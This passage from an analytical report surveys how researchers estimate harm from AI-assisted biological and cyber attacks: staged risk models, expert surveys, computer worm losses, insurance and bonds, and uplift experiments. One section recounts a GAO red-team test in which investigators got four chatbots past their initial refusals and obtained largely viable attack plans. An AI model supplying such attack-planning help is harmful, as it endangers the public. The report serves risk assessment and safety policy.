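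Righetti's two figures are also of different kinds. The 0.15% is a median, but he describes the 2.5 million as a mean over the range from 100,000 to 10 million. The median of such a lopsided distribution is much lower than its mean. If deaths follow a log-normal distribution (a bell curve when plotted on a scale of powers of ten), that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 1 million gives 1,500. This product would equal the overall median if the model only multiplied independent, log-normal inputs, but Righetti also adds up three groups of people, and some of his inputs may not be log-normal, so a simulated median of 2,000 is unsurprising.

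Each run of the simulation produces an expected number of deaths, given the inputs drawn for that run, and the 2,000 is the median across runs. Overall expected harm is the mean across runs, which is higher because the runs with pessimistic inputs pull it up. If the results are roughly log-normal, Righetti's intervals imply a mean about four times the median, or around 8,000 deaths a year without the AI help and nearly 60,000 with it. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the headline increase of 12,000 deaths a year is too low as a measure of expected harm, even if all of Righetti's inputs are right.

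### What the reviewers thought

Righetti asked 11 people to check his model in March and April 2025. Six were specialists, whom he chose partly because they had published differing views. The other five were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. He advised them to spend about five hours on the task, and paid the specialists $1,000 each and the superforecasters $400.

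The reviewers gave a range for every parameter and saw the estimate the model produced from their answers. They then gave their own overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. After reading a summary of the group's answers and reasons, they could revise their answers.

The group's median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%. Their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 8,000. The medians hide serious disagreement among the reviewers, some of whose ranges didn't overlap at all. The reviewers had also read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and numbers, which probably drew their answers towards his. Their review is therefore better evidence that informed people found his estimates reasonable than that they would have reached similar ones on their own.

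The reviewers' answers also weaken one of Righetti's conclusions, because whether the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm depends on whose estimate one uses. Righetti uses $100 billion as the threshold for that definition and values a life at about $8.75 million, so his 12,000 extra deaths come to just over the threshold. The reviewers' 6,000 come to about $52 billion. Among the specialists alone, the median estimate of expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase equivalent to about $18 billion. This subtraction is crude, because the two medians may come from different people.

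The figures here come from the study's full report and differ from those in the abstract on GovAI's website. The abstract gives Righetti's own estimate as a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damages.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

Righetti's thresholds depend on trials with human volunteers, which are slow, expensive and specific to the AI system the volunteers used. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, wanted risk models that people could update from cheap, repeatable tests. In December 2025 it published two papers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

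SaferAI's team sorted attacks by attacker, target and type of attack, and chose nine to model. In one illustration, this sorting gave 560 combinations. The nine range from phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The team favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and dropped those that seemed unrealistic or similar to another on the list. It also kept only scenarios where it expected AI to help the attacker noticeably. That is reasonable for studying how AI helps, but the nine can't show how often AI makes a difference across cybercrime as a whole.

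For each scenario, the team multiplied the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars. It then split the chance of success into as many as 14 stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every stage in the model succeeds.

A Bayesian network connects these quantities. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to those that depend on it, with a probability distribution for each. In this network, the first quantity is an AI model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and the last is the yearly loss. A user enters a new model's score and gets an estimate of the loss.

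The team used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The tasks in each benchmark had to be ranked by difficulty so that experts could estimate an attacker's chance of completing a given stage with full access to an AI model, based on the hardest task that model can solve.

No data connect a benchmark score to a criminal's success, so the answers are entirely expert judgement. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the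 true value lay within that range.

Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates in the roles of five invented experts. A human specialist checked the estimates for implausible values. The team also ran this procedure on the ransomware scenario to compare the two sets of answers.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated results may be systematically too low, which would affect eight of their nine models. It is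 also unknown how accurate the human experts' estimates were.

With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated yearly losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise in phishing by amateurs. They rose further when the team assumed an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The increase came mainly from more attackers in some scenarios, and from a better chance of success or more damage per attack in others. It never came mainly from more attempts by each attacker. There was no clear sign that AI let ransomware groups move from small firms to large ones. The October 2025 results are already dated, since OpenAI announced in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

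In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the losses. The simulated experts explained that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

That alone can lower a mean. Suppose the baseline for an attack is a 90% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $20 million, which has a mean of $2.9 million. If an estimator then says "about $1 million, give or take a little" for the same attack with AI, the mean falls by nearly two thirds, even though the estimator expects the typical loss to stay the same. The reported reductions may come partly from how the estimators expressed uncertainty, so they are weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

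Uncertainty grew with the assumed ability of the AI, as one would expect for systems that nobody has yet used. The human experts' largest estimates raised their mean above the 75th percentile. Some experts were much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong. A few gave wide ranges when they disagreed with the group, while at least one showed almost no such pattern. Unlike in Righetti's model, most of the uncertainty did not come from one or two parameters, so better data on any single factor would reduce it only slightly.

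### Objections and replies

Multiplying the success rates of the steps is accurate only if the steps are independent or if each estimate assumes success at the earlier steps. Suppose two steps each have a 10% success rate. If they are independent, 1% of attackers complete both. If the same talented 10% of attackers succeed at each step, 10% complete both, and multiplying gives an estimate ten times too low. Several people who read a draft of Righetti's report made this point about laboratory and operational success. He responded by estimating the chance of operational success only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, and raised that estimate accordingly. He made the adjustment by judgement, without formally modelling the correlation between the two.

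Murray and colleagues similarly ask experts for the chance that each stage succeeds, given success at the one before. They also draw all the values in a simulation run from the same expert, so that one person's general optimism or pessimism carries through the whole run. But each stage can still only succeed or fail. The model cannot represent a real attacker who gets through a stage clumsily, leaves traces and may be easier to catch later.

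Attackers who fail at one method can also try another, and a model with a single path misses the alternatives. Murray and colleagues partly deal with this by keeping a step broad when there are many ways through it. An expert estimating whether a group would get into a network can allow for methods that nobody has listed, whereas a more detailed model would have to list them. However, a broad step gives less information about where AI helps. Attackers' motives change too, so any fixed rate of attempts may soon be out of date. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s.

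Defenders also adapt, but the cyber models leave this out because the team expects attackers to take up AI faster. Both sets of models assume that the attacker gets full use of the AI. Righetti does this to show what safeguards would be worth. Murray and colleagues say that users could multiply their results by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they left that factor out because current safeguards can fail. The results therefore describe what could happen without a response, and actual losses could be lower.

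Critics may object that figures such as 0.15% suggest knowledge that nobody has, and the historical record can't confirm them. If the true chance of such an epidemic were 1.4% a year, the top of Righetti's baseline interval, a period of 30 years without one would still occur about two times in three. At 0.15% a year, it would occur 96% of the time. So the fact that we have seen no such epidemic doesn't let us distinguish between these two rates, though one is nearly ten times the other.

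Murray and colleagues reply that verbal predictions are worse than numerical ones. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is almost impossible to prove wrong, but anybody can compare a predicted tenfold increase in losses with what happens. This is a good argument for cybercrime, which causes losses every year, but a poor one for epidemics, where the comparison could take centuries. A better defence of Righetti's numbers is that a critic can dispute one input and see how much changing it affects the result. SaferAI's team advises against using its exact figures for decisions and suggests that they are more useful for comparing scenarios.

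SaferAI ran one small test of whether experts would notice bad numbers. The team gave a reviewer 12 probabilities to check, including three it had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. A single reviewer is very little evidence, and he could spot the false values only because he already had a fair idea of the true ones. A reviewer might not notice a wrong number for a step that nobody has observed.

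The models' omissions are a bigger problem for worst-case estimates. Righetti excludes states, larger groups and every weapon except an epidemic virus, and says his results may be better seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level. The nine cyber models can't be added up to get a worldwide total, and SaferAI's team says a wholly new kind of attack would need a different method.

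The cyber models also estimate average yearly losses, and the experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about that average but don't directly show how likely a single enormous loss is. The team acknowledges that a few catastrophic attacks may account for much of the harm and that experts find such events hard to judge by intuition, and it recommends modeling them separately in future work. Until that is done, insurers and emergency planners can't use these models to find the chance of losing more than a given sum.

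### Scenarios without numbers

Some researchers describe possible attacks without estimating how likely they are. A 2026 study by Harvard's Belfer Center used one such method, the pre-mortem, in which people assume that a disaster has already happened and work out how it came about. They can include an official who ignored a warning, or an attacker who changed plans halfway through, without assigning either a probability. This makes it easier to think of attacks that a staged model would leave out.

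The method can't show how likely the disaster is, because everyone starts by assuming that it happened. A detailed story may also persuade people more than it should, because each added detail can make the story easier to picture while making the sequence of events less probable. In a staged model, the analyst multiplies the estimate by a probability below 100% for each added detail, so the estimate falls.

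Murray and colleagues describe two frameworks that fall in between. Chin's explains in words the steps from a hazard to the harm, while one by Wisakanto and colleagues places likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of giving precise figures. Bands suit inputs like Righetti's rate of attempts, where the evidence hardly supports more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. They are less useful for measuring the effect of a safeguard, because one that halved the risk could leave it in the same band.

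Pre-mortems and staged models work best in sequence. A pre-mortem can identify an attack path that nobody had modelled, and a staged model can then show which step matters most. If the path depends on a step that almost nobody completes, AI help with the other steps would add little to the risk, even if the path seemed plausible.

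## Past attacks and insured losses as a guide to the largest harm

Analysts who distrust long chains of estimated probabilities can start from past attacks. A record of past losses shows how often such attacks occur and how much a typical one costs. The largest possible loss must be at least as large as the largest recorded one, but the record doesn't show how much larger it could be.

Computer worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without further help from whoever released them, have a short but usable record. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) count two worms since 2009 that destroyed or locked data and cost at least $1 billion each. Both struck in 2017. WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Two attacks in 16 years is a rate of about 13% a year, and the average loss is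 a little under $1 billion a year.

Even the frequency of such attacks is uncertain. If they occur at random and at a constant rate, observing two in 16 years is consistent with a rate anywhere from one every 45 years to one every two and a half years (90% interval).

### Why the largest past loss is too low a guide

Suppose that each attack is an independent draw from the same distribution of losses. After two attacks, the next one has a one in three chance of being the largest so far, and after 20 attacks it has a one in 21 chance. These chances are the same for any distribution, but the margin by which a new record exceeds the old one depends heavily on the distribution. For example, a new tallest person in a town is usually a centimetre or two taller than the last.

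In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare, very large values account for much of the total. If a loss ten times as large is always ten times as rare, a new record has a 50% chance of being at least twice the old one and a 10% chance of being at least ten times as large.

This pattern also makes the average loss hard to estimate from a small number of attacks. If losses follow it from $1 billion up to a ceiling of $1 trillion, the mean is about $6.9 billion. Fewer than one attack in 100 costs more than $100 billion, yet those attacks account for a third of the mean. A record of 20 attacks has an 83% chance of containing none of them, so averaging its losses would probably underestimate the mean.

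Halstead and Righetti expect worm losses to be heavy-tailed because worms spread exponentially. Before a researcher stopped WannaCry, the number of infected computers was doubling about every 1.2 hours. At that rate, one more hour would have multiplied the total by about 1.8.

A longer record is of limited help because the older attacks differ from the newer ones and were poorly measured. Researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset lists 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, 13 of them from before 2005. Individual hackers probably released many of the early ones, and better email filters and automatic updates have since made that much harder. The damage figures are also unreliable. The dataset gives $65 billion for a 2003 worm called SoBig, but speakers and sources at a congressional hearing that year gave figures from $500 million to $30 billion. Johansmeyer himself doubts the figures, and chose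 the highest available to show that even those were lower than many people feared. Halstead and Righetti therefore use his data to judge how often people release worms, and estimate the losses separately.

### What the 2017 worms cost

North Korea apparently released WannaCry to collect ransoms. It infected about 230,000 computers in about seven hours before a security researcher triggered a kill switch that its makers had left in the code. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to multinational companies and to firms in Russia. It infected perhaps 670,000 computers, about three quarters of them in Ukraine.

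Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate of the losses from NotPetya with a published method, a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. Crosignani and colleagues counted $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. They also estimated that firms further down the supply chain lost $7.3 billion in revenue, by comparing them with similar firms that the attack had not affected. The total is $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 money.

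This estimate may be too high, because rivals may have picked up the lost sales or customers may have bought later. It may be too low because it leaves out governments and every Ukrainian company. Adding a rough allowance for Ukraine raises it to $17 billion. A different calculation gives only $2.6 billion. It starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, then adjusts the cost per computer for incomes in other countries. In the article that quoted the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the academic study and settle on a figure on the order of $10 billion.

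WannaCry's total cost is even harder to estimate, because nobody seems to have published a systematic study of it. If each infected computer had cost as much as with NotPetya, the total would be about $4 billion. That is probably an upper bound, since WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Another approach is to scale up from the cost to England's National Health Service, but the available figures differ widely. One study put the cost to its hospitals at about £6 million, while the health department put the cost to the service at £92 million. Halstead and Righetti derive a total of about $1 billion from the hospital study, using assumptions they call highly subjective, and consider $1 billion to $4 billion credible.

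So even the floor under the maximum is uncertain by a factor of about six, nine years after the event.

### From the actual attack to a worse one

Both attacks could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained an off switch, NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to one country, and computers with a recent update were protected from the flaw both worms used. Halstead and Righetti ask what the attacks would have cost in 2017 without these limits. They compare three rough extrapolations with scenarios that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2019.

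| Assumption | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| NotPetya costs the whole world 0.5% of GDP | $408 billion |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
| Lloyd's three worm scenarios | $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion |

(The inputs in the third row multiply to $50 billion, not the $25 billion that the report gives. The order of magnitude is much the same.)

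The trillions in the first row are not credible. They come from an extrapolation in which the worm infects 444 million computers after 13 more hours, more than the roughly 400 million that were vulnerable. Growth would have slowed well before then as the worm ran out of new targets and owners disconnected their machines. The extrapolation also assumes that each infected computer adds the same loss, but a company that loses a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst versions would have cost on the order of $100 billion. Because defences have improved since 2017, they treat about $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm today.

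The four methods support the $100 billion estimate less than they seem to. Two depend on claims by Ukrainian officials in a single news article, and the first gives a range so wide that almost any figure would fit it. The estimate therefore comes mostly from Lloyd's and from the judgement of Halstead and Righetti. It is sensible as a reasonable worst case, because each change from the real event is small and easy to dispute. It is much weaker as a ceiling, because the method considers only worms like the two that happened.

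### Who could do it, and who would

To estimate how likely such an attack is, Halstead and Righetti use a staged model with fewer steps than those in the previous section. They divide attackers into five classes by skill and resources. For each class they multiply the chance that its members could build a destructive worm by the chance that at least one of them would want to release it in a given year. If the result for class *i* is pᵢ, then

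chance of at least one attack = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

They multiply this by the damage per attack. They count only the first major attack in a year, because it might lead to better security or to imitators, and either would change the odds of a second.

They think the hardest step is developing an "elite exploit", a program that can take control of widely used software remotely without any action by the victim. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published several that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both worms used them within about two months. No comparable worm has appeared since. Governments pay millions of dollars for such programs, which suggests that even states find them hard to make.

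The table shows the model's inputs, assuming no further progress in AI. Each cell gives the median estimates of Halstead and Righetti, the cybersecurity experts they surveyed and the superforecasters they surveyed, in that order.

| Attacker | Would release a worm if able | Could develop an elite exploit | Could do the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99%, 90%, 99% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 1% |
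| Professional hacker | 85%, 85%, 99% | 0.1%, 0%, 0.5% | 8%, 0%, 7% |
| Team of ten | 4%, 60%, 90% | 6%, 1%, 25% | 33%, 5%, 50% |
| State team of 100 | 4%, 57%, 18% | 33%, 27%, 70% | 100%, 55%, 95% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3%, 35%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 95% | 100%, 98%, 99% |

With these medians, the formula gives a yearly attack probability of about 4% for Halstead and Righetti, 26% for the superforecasters and 38% for the experts. The historical rate of 13% falls within this range, but the check is rough because medians in the same row may come from different people.

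Most of the gap comes from disagreement about motives. Nearly everyone agrees that the most capable states could build such a worm, but the median expert puts the chance that one of them would release it at 35%, while Halstead and Righetti put it at 3%. Halstead and Righetti argue that states in this top class have released such a worm only once in 26 years, when Russia released NotPetya, and that it also hurt Russia's own companies. WannaCry earned only about $250,000 in ransoms, while North Korea recently stole up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. Criminal gangs also have reason to be careful. The gang behind Conficker, a 2008 worm, infected so many computers and drew so much attention that it never used them for a major attack.

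Halstead and Righetti's model assumes that everyone in a class has the same ability, a weakness that matters most for AI. Under this assumption, a 2% chance that a random hacker could build a worm becomes a 2% chance that the whole class could. If AI instead gave each professional hacker a separate 2% chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% with five willing hackers, and success would be almost certain with 500. The model would give about 2% in both cases, because the chance that at least one hacker is willing is close to 100%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better.

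### What the survey found

The experts and superforecasters took part in a pilot survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had responses from 13 superforecasters and 8 experts. The second, in December and January, again had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. The expert medians in the table come from those 4 people.

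Respondents considered a hypothetical finding that access to frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits within three months. They were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. In this scenario, the median expert's estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 rose about 3.5-fold, to 41%. The median superforecaster's estimate tripled, to 15%.

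The experts' estimates of total expected damage for the year rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the superforecasters' estimates rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. The staged model gave a smaller increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counts only the first major attack and caps damage at $150 billion.

Halstead and Righetti find the survey's starting figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible because they are more than ten times the historical average. This comparison is weaker than it looks, since the average of a short record of heavy-tailed losses is usually too low. The median expert gave about a 0.1% chance that worms would cost between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in the year. At that probability, a $3 trillion loss alone adds about $3 billion to the expected damage, and 16 years without such a loss is hardly evidence against a 0.1% annual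 chance. A better reason for doubt is that a worm that costly would do several times the damage of Lloyd's worst scenario.

Respondents disagreed most about whether states would be willing to release a worm and about how capable mid-tier attackers are. Some experts put the chance that a state team of 100 could develop an elite exploit at 1% to 5%, while several others put it above 50%. The median respondent thought that safeguards on a model kept under the developer's control would reduce the risk compared with an open release, and that giving trusted defenders the model four months early would also reduce it. Some expected little effect from either measure, and several doubted that four months was long enough to find and fix the flaws.

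Survey respondents also estimated when AI would reach the level in the scenario. The report's summary gives median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, though a later section puts both a year later. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which was far better at this kind of work than earlier models. On a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, its predecessor had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Halstead and Righetti say the dates now look conservative, but they don't claim that Mythos has reached the level. The evidence came from Anthropic's own expert teams, and no single exploit they reported met the full definition of an elite one. However, Halstead and Righetti could not rule out that a freely available version without safeguards would qualify.

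### The record for biological attacks

An analyst can at least start with two large attacks when estimating the worst case for worms, and argue about how much worse they could have been. Analysts have no comparable event to extrapolate from for epidemics, because no lone attacker or small group has ever started a large one. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, but anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so the death toll is almost no help in estimating how many people a contagious agent could kill.

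We can't tell from the absence of such an epidemic whether its yearly chance is 0.15% or nearly ten times that. The lower bound on the largest possible harm is also of little use, because it is only five deaths, while Righetti's estimate is 2.5 million.

### How insurers work with a short record

Insurers often have to cover events that have rarely or never happened. One way they estimate the losses is with a set scenario, in which experts fix the details of an imagined event and every insurer works out what it would owe. In the mildest of Lloyd's worm scenarios, for example, the worm infects 250,000 companies and locks about 30 million computers. Lloyd's counts $350 per machine for cleanup and the revenue that companies lose while they can't work, and uses a multiplier to estimate losses among their suppliers and customers. Of the $85 billion total, about $50 billion is lost output and consumption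 at the infected companies, and only $1 billion is ransom.

Lloyd's gives no probabilities for its scenarios, describing them only as unlikely but plausible. It can also misjudge what is plausible. After consulting experts, Lloyd's estimated that a worm could infect at most around 40% of the computers in one company's network. But as Halstead and Righetti point out, the 2017 worms had already infected about 90% of the computers at a Ukrainian bank and 70% at the country's post office.

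A catastrophe model estimates how likely losses of different sizes are. For hurricanes, modellers simulate perhaps 10,000 years of storms, estimate the damage each storm would do to the insured buildings and calculate the claims. They then rank the years by loss. A loss at least as large as the 40th worst is expected about once in 250 years, and an insurer might use that figure as its probable maximum loss. The method works without a long record of disasters because physics limits the storms and engineers can study how buildings fail. The designers of a computer worm, by contrast, can choose a target that nobody included in the model.

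The probable maximum loss can also change suddenly. Suppose an insurer would lose $100 million in its worst ordinary year in 250, and $2 billion from a major worm. If the chance of the worm is 0.2% a year, it comes about once in 500 years and the probable maximum loss stays at about $100 million. If AI triples the chance to 0.6%, the worm comes more than once in 250 years and the figure jumps to $2 billion. The insurer's expected loss from the worm rises only from $4 million to $12 million a year. Nobody can measure the difference between 0.2% and 0.6% from past attacks, yet that difference determines whether the insurer prepares for the worm.

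### Would compulsory insurance produce better estimates?

Some researchers want governments to require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, partly because insurers would then have to work out how likely and costly these are. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers with their own money at risk would model the danger, inspect developers and demand safeguards. He works for a start-up that insures AI risks, though he says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

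Trout's best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident in about every 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated one in every 20,000. Trout says only the insurers had the right order of magnitude. He also says AI should be easier to test than a reactor was, because testers can cheaply attack a live system to see how it fails.

The case shows that people with money at stake can make a good estimate from little data. But it is one case and concerns how often accidents happen, not how bad the worst would be. Insurers have less reason to study severity, because their policies have limits. An insurer that covers a developer for up to $500 million pays the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it gains nothing by finding out which is more likely.

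When someone misuses a model, the developer's liability insurer pays only if the developer is legally responsible, and a court may blame the attacker instead. The insurer would therefore be estimating the outcome of lawsuits more than the harm. Trout recognises the general problem and suggests making developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more pessimistic and doubt that liability insurers would price their cover in ways that make AI firms safer. Trout concedes that some cyber insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the insured company to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

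Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favours a narrow insurance requirement covering only catastrophic risks. It would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and would bar them from meeting the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Such a subsidiary would have little independence. A mutual would have more, but a government would still have to see the mutual's risk models to learn from them, and it could require their disclosure directly. Compulsory publication would probably be more useful for a worst-case estimate than compulsory insurance.

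### Catastrophe bonds

Another proposal is to transfer the risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes a catastrophe bond for AI, modelled on those that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

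The commentary assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that amount on top, for a total return of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most 0.5% of a $100 billion loss from a worm, though the market might grow to several billion dollars.

A traded price could give outsiders a continuous, public estimate of the risk, which no other method here provides. But it would combine the chance of a catastrophe with investors' dislike of uncertainty. By the commentary's formula, a 12% return could mean an expected loss of 2% plus a premium five times as large, or an expected loss of 4% plus a premium twice as large. The price would also reflect investors' fear of a fall in technology shares, which would probably accompany any AI catastrophe. And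 like an insurer with a policy limit, investors can't lose more than they put in, so the price would provide little information about the size of the largest losses.

The developer and the investors must also agree on what counts as a catastrophe. AI Frontiers considers a court award, which could take years, and a measurable event, which allows quick payment but may not match the harm. A third choice is a threshold for losses across the whole industry, which avoids arguments about whose model caused the losses but weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

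### Insurers are moving the other way

For now, many insurers are trying to avoid AI losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Most existing policies still cover AI because they don't mention it, but that could change when customers renew. A few specialist insurers offer explicit cover, with limits of no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer.

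Insurers have reasons to exclude AI risks other than an expectation of catastrophe. Much of what worries them is ordinary litigation, such as copyright claims and lawsuits over chatbots. They may also refuse a modest risk if they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine tests insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and whether the insurer knows as much about the risk as the customer does. A worst-case estimate needs the first two, so the exclusions are good evidence that insurers don't have reliable figures for them either.

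The exclusions also make the record harder to improve, because insurers that don't cover AI losses receive no claims showing how large those losses are. CSIS proposes collecting the missing figures in a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the reporting system for aviation safety. The database would help most with small, frequent losses, and insurers would still have to rely on scenarios to estimate the largest ones.

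## Experiments on what an AI model adds to an attacker

Researchers can test part of what a new AI model would add to an attacker by giving people a task related to an attack and comparing those who have the model with those who don't. Past attacks and insurance claims can't show what the model would add, because they predate it. In the formula for added harm, these experiments provide evidence on the rise in the success rate, which analysts otherwise have to estimate by judgement.

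| Design | What the testers compare | What it informs in a risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People with the model and people with only the internet, doing the same task | The rise in the success rate for the steps in the trial |
| Expert grading of plans | Plans written with and without the model | Success at planning, and perhaps the share of people who try |
| Benchmark against specialists | The model's answers and those of experts | The quality of the advice, which affects the success rate |
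| Developer's test with safeguards removed | The strongest version a user might obtain and the models already available | The most help a user could get at each step, and the baseline |

None of these designs measures severity, because the testers stop long before anyone could get hurt. A trial could lead Righetti to triple his estimate of the chance of an epidemic, but he would have no reason to change his estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Estimating deaths from a trial result requires a staged model like his.

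### Plans on paper

Planning exercises came first because they are cheap and safe. The best known is a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, which RAND ran in 2023 and published in 2024. Small teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Specialists graded the plans, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Righetti's figure of 3.5 out of 9 for teams with only the internet comes from this exercise. Although the study had a comparison group, it is now mostly of historical interest because it had few teams and used models from 2023.

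The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had no such group when it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026, in a study released on 18 November. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an economic-damage scenario. All four platforms resisted at first, but the investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They checked it through research, site visits and conversations with experts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that they judged the plans "largely viable", though some of the material contained mistakes. GAO withheld its prompts and did not say which platform had produced which plan.

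Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that GAO had no baseline for what people could do without an AI model and so had not measured uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The company questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside its investigation's scope.

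Anthropic is right about what the tests measured, but GAO still made a claim about uplift in speed. In a passage quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were on the internet, but added that plans which "could have taken weeks or months" had taken hours. GAO had no investigators working with search alone, so it had no baseline to support that claim.

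The claim deserves a proper test, because saving time could change the risk considerably. Suppose a plan takes 12 hours with AI and 96 hours without it, and that half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort doubles, as Righetti estimated. The effort doubles three times between 12 and 96, so only one in eight of the people willing to spend 12 hours would last for 96. AI would then multiply the number of finished plans by eight, even if the plans were no better. (Righetti's estimate concerns projects of months, so this is only an illustration.)

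OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators supplied or found elsewhere. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and said that ChatGPT had provided information usable in an attack. But the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience when they put the plans together, as MeriTalk reports. The tests are therefore weak evidence of what an untrained attacker who has to rely on the chatbot could do.

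GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance, that its results applied only to the time of testing and that they couldn't be used to compare platforms. All four developers said they had since improved their products. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model and said the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO's report contains no independent check of that result.

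The tests are better evidence of how likely an attacker is to get past a model's safeguards, a factor that SaferAI left out of its cyber models. GAO succeeded in all four of its attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 40%, and federal investigators aren't typical users. Even so, an analyst could hardly assume that the safeguards of early 2026 would have stopped a capable and patient attacker.

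### Questions that stump specialists

Once testers have human scores for a benchmark, a developer can run it on every new model without recruiting volunteers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, wrote a benchmark of 322 questions about what to do when a virology experiment goes wrong. Three dozen leading experts tried portions of the test and scored 22% on average, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

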